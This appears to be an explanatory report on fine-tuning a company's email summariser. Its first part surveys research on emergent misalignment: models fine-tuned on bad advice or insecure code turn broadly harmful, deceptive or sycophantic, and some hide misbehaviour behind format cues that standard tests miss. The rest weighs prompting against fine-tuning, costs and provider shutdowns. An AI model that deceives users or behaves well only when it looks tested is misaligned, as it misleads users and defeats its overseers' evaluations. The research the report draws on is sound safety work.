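The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which are harder for a reviewer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

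Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to the model as another character, such as a "bad boy".

These datasets were artificial, and every answer in them was bad. In the OpenAI experiments, data written by people had weaker effects, causing broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site and found that training on the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and that training on even the highest-rated ones caused some.

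The company's emails pose little risk if the summaries are accurate. Old replies to customers could be riskier. If staff used to wrongly tell people that they had no right to a refund, those replies are subtly bad legal advice.

### A persona already in the model

A reward gives a model very little information about how to behave, so Wang's team argues that the model must already contain something like a general idea of a bad character, which training only has to strengthen. They looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split these into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then found the features whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice, and strengthened or weakened them.

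Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models learn such characters in pretraining.

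Nadaf tested the idea by identifying the persona before any harmful training. He gave a Qwen model the same answer twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Repeating this in four fields produced four sets of directions that overlapped far more than chance would predict. Together, these directions define a small subspace of the model's activations.

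The experiment then removed this subspace during training. If $h$ is a list of activations and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

For example, removing the first direction from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). When Nadaf removed the subspace at every step, training on bad advice produced no misaligned answers, compared with 27.7% in an ordinary run. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona to the untouched model, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as the amount added increased.

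This is good evidence that the persona plays a causal role, but it comes from a single model, and removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on. Giving reckless advice may be part of the same persona, in which case the removal could have prevented the model from learning the advice at all, not just from spreading it to other topics. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

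One measurement fits the persona account less well. As the account predicts, the first gradient step on flawed code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version did. But a step on harmless chat data pushed it at least as much, so the direction of the first step can't fully explain the misaligned answers.

Another possible explanation is forgetting. Giordani argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the only cause, because Wang's team got the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version gave some harmful answers from the start but became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice.

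Separately trained models also seem to share some of the internal components involved in misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Three of the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most closely linked to misalignment were the same in all three copies. On a test of only nine questions, restoring each copy's five heads to their original behaviour cut the share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

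### A broad solution that is easier to learn

Nothing in the training data limits the bad advice to one topic, but a model could still learn to give bad financial advice without changing its behavior on other topics. Soligo and colleagues (2026) proposed a reason why this usually doesn't happen. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable.

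A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is $a$ on every topic, plus an extra $b$ on financial questions. Both start at zero, and training on bad financial advice requires $a + b = 1$.

| Solution | $a$ | $b$ | Size of change, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ | Bad advice on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Smallest change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

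Each gradient step on a financial example moves $a$ and $b$ equally, so training ends at the second solution, and half of the bad behaviour spreads to other topics. If the data also included good answers on other topics, $a$ would have to return to zero. A real model has billions of weights, but the example shows that behaviour learned on one topic can spread to others even when nothing in the data rewards the spread.

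Zhang's team looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. They compared pairs of runs in which one model had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. With more than 200 test questions, the largest gap in behavior was only 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. This supports the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but changing the schedule is a limited way to search, and the runs may all have reached the same solution.

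The two explanations are compatible. If pretraining has already taught the model to play a bad character on any topic, strengthening that character may require a smaller change than adding a new rule for financial questions.

### Uneven effects and different kinds of misalignment

An average rate of misaligned answers can hide large differences between questions. Nadaf's misaligned model gave misaligned answers almost half the time on some questions and never on others. Zhang and colleagues partly predicted such differences from a model's activations on each question before the harmful training, which explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

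Misalignment also comes in different kinds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their measure is the increase in a bad behaviour as a share of the room it had to increase:

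$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model deceived users in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. These are the results for four of the models, averaged over the datasets:

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
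| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B looks nearly unaffected on average, but its deception score rose almost as much as Llama's. The usual eight questions do not detect such changes. After training on insecure code, the models had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

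The largest and smallest effects in the table should be interpreted with caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may just be poor answers. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the low-rank adapters left many of its components unchanged, which may be why its behavior hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once.

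### A remedy and its cost

Further training on good data can undo much of the damage. Wang's team used about 200 harmless examples to restore normal behaviour in a model trained on insecure code. However, the misalignment may remain under particular conditions. Dubiński's team trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that looked like programming tasks.

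Mixing good data in from the start had the same weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to answer as a Python string. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

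Kaczér and colleagues tried to choose the good examples more carefully. They scored each candidate by how much worse a misaligned model predicts it than an aligned one:

$$s = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{misaligned}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean loss per token, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps very low losses from dominating. An example with losses of 0.9 and 0.6 scores about 0.5. A misaligned model assigns low probability to high-scoring examples, so training on them counteracts the bad persona. The researchers excluded refusals because they had made the model's answers less coherent, then added the highest-scoring remaining examples to four harmful datasets, increasing their size by 5%.

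This table gives the average results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on general questions, next to the results with a KL penalty:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Harmful data alone | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| With 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The selected examples nearly eliminated the misalignment but left about one in eight answers incoherent. They also require some extra training and a one-time scoring of every candidate by several models. The KL penalty kept answers coherent, but it can prevent useful learning. On a task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30 to 38%, while training with the penalty scored no more than 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew. The selected examples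 didn't hold back learning on either task, so they are the better choice for an unusual task. The misalignment tests used standard questions, though, and don't rule out misalignment that appears only in response to cues from the training data.

### Testing outside the training data

The score on the 50 held-out emails doesn't measure any of these effects, so the company should also test the summariser on tasks and behaviour that its training data doesn't cover. It should run the same tests on the original model to see what changed. The tests could include emails in other languages, questions about other subjects, requests the summariser ought to refuse and questions where an honest answer is unwelcome. The company should score each kind of behaviour separately.

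Some of the tests should look like the training data. The company could ask a question about making quick money directly, then put the same question inside a customer email and ask for an answer under the labels "Problem" and "Request". The support desk will use that format every day, and if the model misbehaves only in that format, the direct question won't reveal it.

Rare behaviour takes many samples to detect. If 1% of answers are misaligned, a test with 100 independent answers will miss the problem 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 300 answers, the chance of missing it falls to 5%.

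## Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and feedback in practice

The company still has to decide whether to train a model. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends first writing tests of the output, then writing a prompt, and fine-tuning only if the use case calls for it.

### Test first, then prompt

The company already has 50 validation emails and 50 test emails. It should add some awkward ones to each set, such as an out-of-office reply and an email with two requests. A summary passes if it follows the house format, includes every request and contains only information that the email supports.

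The same tests should apply to every version, prompted or fine-tuned. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) warns that a team that fine-tunes without a clear specification and tests is "guessing twice", once about the training data and once about whether the result is better.

Staff should revise the prompt using only the validation emails, because a prompt can overfit too. Suppose they get these results on the original 50:

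| Prompt | Right format | Every request included |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this email" | 4 | 33 |
| The house rules in full | 41 | 40 |
| The rules and five example summaries | 46 | 43 |

In all four remaining format failures, the output is too long. Software can count the words and prompt the model for a shorter version, so these failures don't justify any training.

The examples seem to have helped with missing requests, but the evidence is weak. If they fixed four emails and broke one, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time even if neither prompt were better. *Augur* (2026) reports much clearer results from fine-tuning. Across 50 cases, training Llama-3-8B with a low-rank adapter fixed 23 and broke one. The same training on Qwen3-1.7B fixed one and broke 21, because the model became worse at following the required format. A result from one model may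 therefore not hold for another.

Some faults occur because the model lacks information, such as whether Dana's kettle is under warranty. The remedy is to include the order record in the prompt rather than train the model.

### Matching the fault to the signal

If a gap remains after all this, the type of fault suggests what to train on:

| Remaining fault | Training signal | What the company collects |
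|---|---|---|
| Wrong format, or a convention nobody can fully put into words | Demonstrations | Drafts corrected by staff |
| Staff prefer a different emphasis or tone | Comparisons | Choices between two summaries |
| Errors that software or a clear rubric can detect | Scores from a grader | Emails with known answers |

OpenAI's guide similarly suggests supervised fine-tuning for a specific format, and direct preference optimisation for tone and for summaries that focus on the right things. It suggests reinforcement fine-tuning only for specialised reasoning on which experts agree.

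The missing requests could belong in either of the last two rows. If staff agree on what counts as a request, they can list the requests in each training email and have a grader look for them. If they disagree about which details to include in 25 words, comparisons are more suitable.

### Comparisons that fine-tuning won

A project on medieval charters has a task much like the company's. Scholars in Bavaria summarise each Latin charter in one German sentence that names the issuer, the legal act and the recipient, in that order. In *HistXLS*, Schöffel, Zeulner and colleagues (2026) used 1,332 charters with summaries for training and 167 for testing. Their overall score, from 0 to 1, averages five measures: wording, meaning, resemblance to the scholars' summaries as a group, length and compliance with six rules.

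Spelling out the rules in the prompt raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 0.58 to 0.69. As examples were added, the overall score peaked at ten examples, but the score for obeying the rules fell steadily, from 0.84 with none to 0.64 with 30. The strongest prompted model, with 70 billion weights, reached 0.712 with the best prompt. A fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model beat that, and a fine-tuned 72-billion-weight model scored highest.

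A good prompt came fairly close to fine-tuning, at least for the larger models. The score also favours fine-tuning, because much of it measures how closely a summary resembles the scholars' own. No part of the score measures whether a summary is true to the charter.

Fine-tuning won by far more on a narrower task, deciding when an assistant should ask a user to clarify a question. If the conversation has covered two credit cards and the user asks about "this credit card", the assistant should ask which one. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, trained a low-rank adapter for a 3-billion-weight Granite model on 3,509 examples. These are the shares of correct decisions:

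| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Seemingly ambiguous but clear in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B, fine-tuned | 96.6% | 91.3% | 96.2% |
| Granite 3B, prompted | 64.8% | 26.9% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.4% | 48.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 73.1% | 93.3% | 48.1% |

An assistant that never asked for clarification would score 72.8%, because 279 of the 383 test questions are clear. GPT-5.6 Sol scored barely higher because it asked too often, while GPT-4o asked too rarely.

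Every prompted model received the same instructions, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also built many of the tricky questions from ones that another language model had wrongly treated as ambiguous, which makes the test especially hard for prompted models. The difference between the two Granite rows is still strong evidence that training helped.

*When Rubrics Change* (2026) found a smaller benefit from fine-tuning on essay scoring. Llama 3.1 8B reached 37.2% accuracy when prompted without examples and 39.9% after fine-tuning. Its F1 score rose more, from 0.222 to 0.353, because the prompted model mostly gave a few common grades and missed the rare ones.

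### Comparisons that prompting won, or nearly won

Software can also improve a prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs a prompt on a few examples, then gives a language model the outputs, the scores and written feedback on the errors so that it can rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on those examples, the program tests it on a larger set. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, so the search doesn't get stuck improving one prompt that did well early on.

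On six tasks with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, GEPA's optimised prompts averaged 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for reinforcement learning with GRPO and 45.2% for the original prompts. GEPA used an average of about 3,900 attempts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. Two document-search tasks account for more than nine-tenths of GEPA's lead, and GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics. In one of the search tasks, an optimised prompt for another model included an instruction to look for the missing facts instead of paraphrasing the question. A rule like that is easy to write down, but a model that receives only scores has to discover it by trial and error.

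*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer, on 46 test sets from published papers. With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the published system on 12 of them. Those 12 included all 8 test sets where the published system hadn't trained on the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

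The most common reason for falling short was a convention that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one dataset, "Incitement to Violence" included posts that promoted hate groups. A house format can have such conventions too. For example, staff may always treat a question about postage as a request without having written this down.

Šuppa and Kopčan then used 500 labelled examples, plus a validation set, to try to close the gap to the published systems on 13 tasks:

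| Method | Typical cost to build | Median share of gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the published system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | $0.04 | 23% | 0 |
| Jev with optimised questions | $1.66 | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned small classifier | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 |
| 27-billion-weight Qwen model with a low-rank adapter | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 |

Eight of the tasks were chosen because unstated conventions had caused large gaps, and the optimiser was developed using their test data. But the optimiser also closed 72% of the gap on the other five tasks, which were added afterwards. The table's rows use different models, so it compares practical options, not the effect of training alone. The tasks also involve choosing, ranking or scoring, which is easier to optimise than writing.

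*Progressive Code Integration for Abstractive Bug Report Summarization* (2025) tested a writing task, summarizing bug reports, and found that prompting often matched or beat fine-tuning. However, it compared prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with different models that had been fine-tuned, so the results may reflect the models rather than the methods.

Prompting may also work as well as fine-tuning, or better, on unfamiliar inputs. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through training, and found that the models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt. In the artificial-language experiments in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning did better on material like the training data, but the two methods did equally well on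 other material.

### Savings and costs

OpenAI's guide says that fine-tuning can shorten prompts, reduce costs and make a smaller model good enough for a task. The savings depend on the number of requests.

Suppose the rules and examples take up 1,500 tokens and the company receives 1,000 emails a day. At $2 per million input tokens, removing them would save $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text stored from earlier requests, the saving falls to $110 a year. Writing 200 example summaries at five minutes each would take 17 hours of staff time, which would cost more than $110.

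Smaller models offer larger savings. According to *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running language models, Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-weight model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion weights. But a company that serves its own model also pays when nobody is using it. Couch (2026), in *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, puts the rent for one H100 processor at $44,000 a year. A typical coding workload would have to process 182,000 tokens a minute, day and night, to cost that much on Claude Sonnet 5.

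The company would need to summarize about 86,000 emails a day to reach that point. With 500 input tokens and 40 output tokens per email, Sonnet 5 would cost $0.0014 a summary at the prices Couch gives, so $44,000 would pay for that many emails a day for a year. Not every tuned model needs a rented H100, though. Schöffel and colleagues say their models with 3 to 8 billion weights run on consumer hardware. Couch also accepts that fine-tuning can make sense for very large volumes or for work that can wait.

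The training run itself is cheap. Couch estimates that training a low-rank adapter on 1,000 examples for a model with 8 billion weights costs a few dollars, but that the first usable version takes several weeks of specialists' time. The company also has to test for side effects and repeat much of the work when it changes the underlying model.

Prompts can also need reworking when the model changes. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, a prompt optimised for Gemini cut Qwen3-8B's score from 50.7 to 23.6. But Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. Trying an old prompt on a new model still takes much less work than retraining.

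### The end of OpenAI's self-serve service

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new training jobs |
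| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with fine-tuned models built on them |

A GPT-4.1 model trained on the last possible day would therefore work for about a week, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although it says on the same page that it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't fine-tune that model because OpenAI isn't adding new models to the fine-tuning service. The company should keep copies of its examples and tests outside any provider's platform so it can reuse them elsewhere.

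OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning.

Other explanations are opinion or guesswork. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both providers and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools, thinks that most engineers don't want to fine-tune models, but that a small elite trains them more than ever. On OpenAI's forum, a user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and one in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of processors.

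### What remains available

Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI models, on its own schedule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a February post on the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) said that existing customers could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until 31 March 2027. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models will keep running for a year after Microsoft ends training for them. In May, Sawers reported that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that Amazon still offered it for Claude through Bedrock.

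With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company avoids this dependence on one provider's schedule. It can train them on its own machines or through a service. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one such service, in which customers write the training program and Tinker runs it on its processors. By October 2026 Tinker had offered more than 30 models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and those it offers now have between 4 billion and a trillion weights. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* is a similar service that offers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

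### Is fine-tuning still necessary?

The case against fine-tuning depends on how quickly general models improve. Couch tried a simple coding task that, at the end of 2025, no model with fewer than 35 billion weights had completed in ten attempts. By September 2026, an 8-billion-weight model succeeded eight times out of ten. A company that had spent those months tuning a small model might have done as well by waiting. *when to fine tune and when not to*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, argues that many teams that now fine-tune models could get good results with prompts or simple workflows.

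Thinking Machines Lab says that its business customers have trained models that beat the best general ones at the customers' own tasks, but it sells the training, so this isn't neutral evidence. Couch is suspicious of such results because a small model can often do very well on one benchmark while losing the broader abilities that real work requires. That is a good reason to use varied tests, but it doesn't account for every good result. When he and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Granite model on conversations about banking and telecoms, two fields outside its training data, it kept its lead over the prompted models.

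Better instruction following also doesn't help when nobody has written the instruction. Šuppa and Kopčan tested a recent model and attributed 18 of its 34 shortfalls mainly to unstated conventions. But writing such conventions into the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full optimised questions. The company's word limit and labels are easy to state, so its need to train a model should shrink as models improve. Its staff's sense of which details matter may be harder to put into a prompt.

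Privacy is mainly a reason to run an open-weight model in-house, which the company can do without fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive if the company's hardware can run only a small model, since small models tend to gain the most. However, Couch points out that a company may need customers' consent to fine-tune a model on their messages, and that a model that memorises those messages could reveal them to other users. The company should remove names and order details from its training emails, or replace them with invented ones.

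If the company does fine-tune, it should try its best prompt on each promising new general model and run the same tests. Once a new model with that prompt does as well as the fine-tuned model at a similar cost, the company can retire the fine-tuned model.
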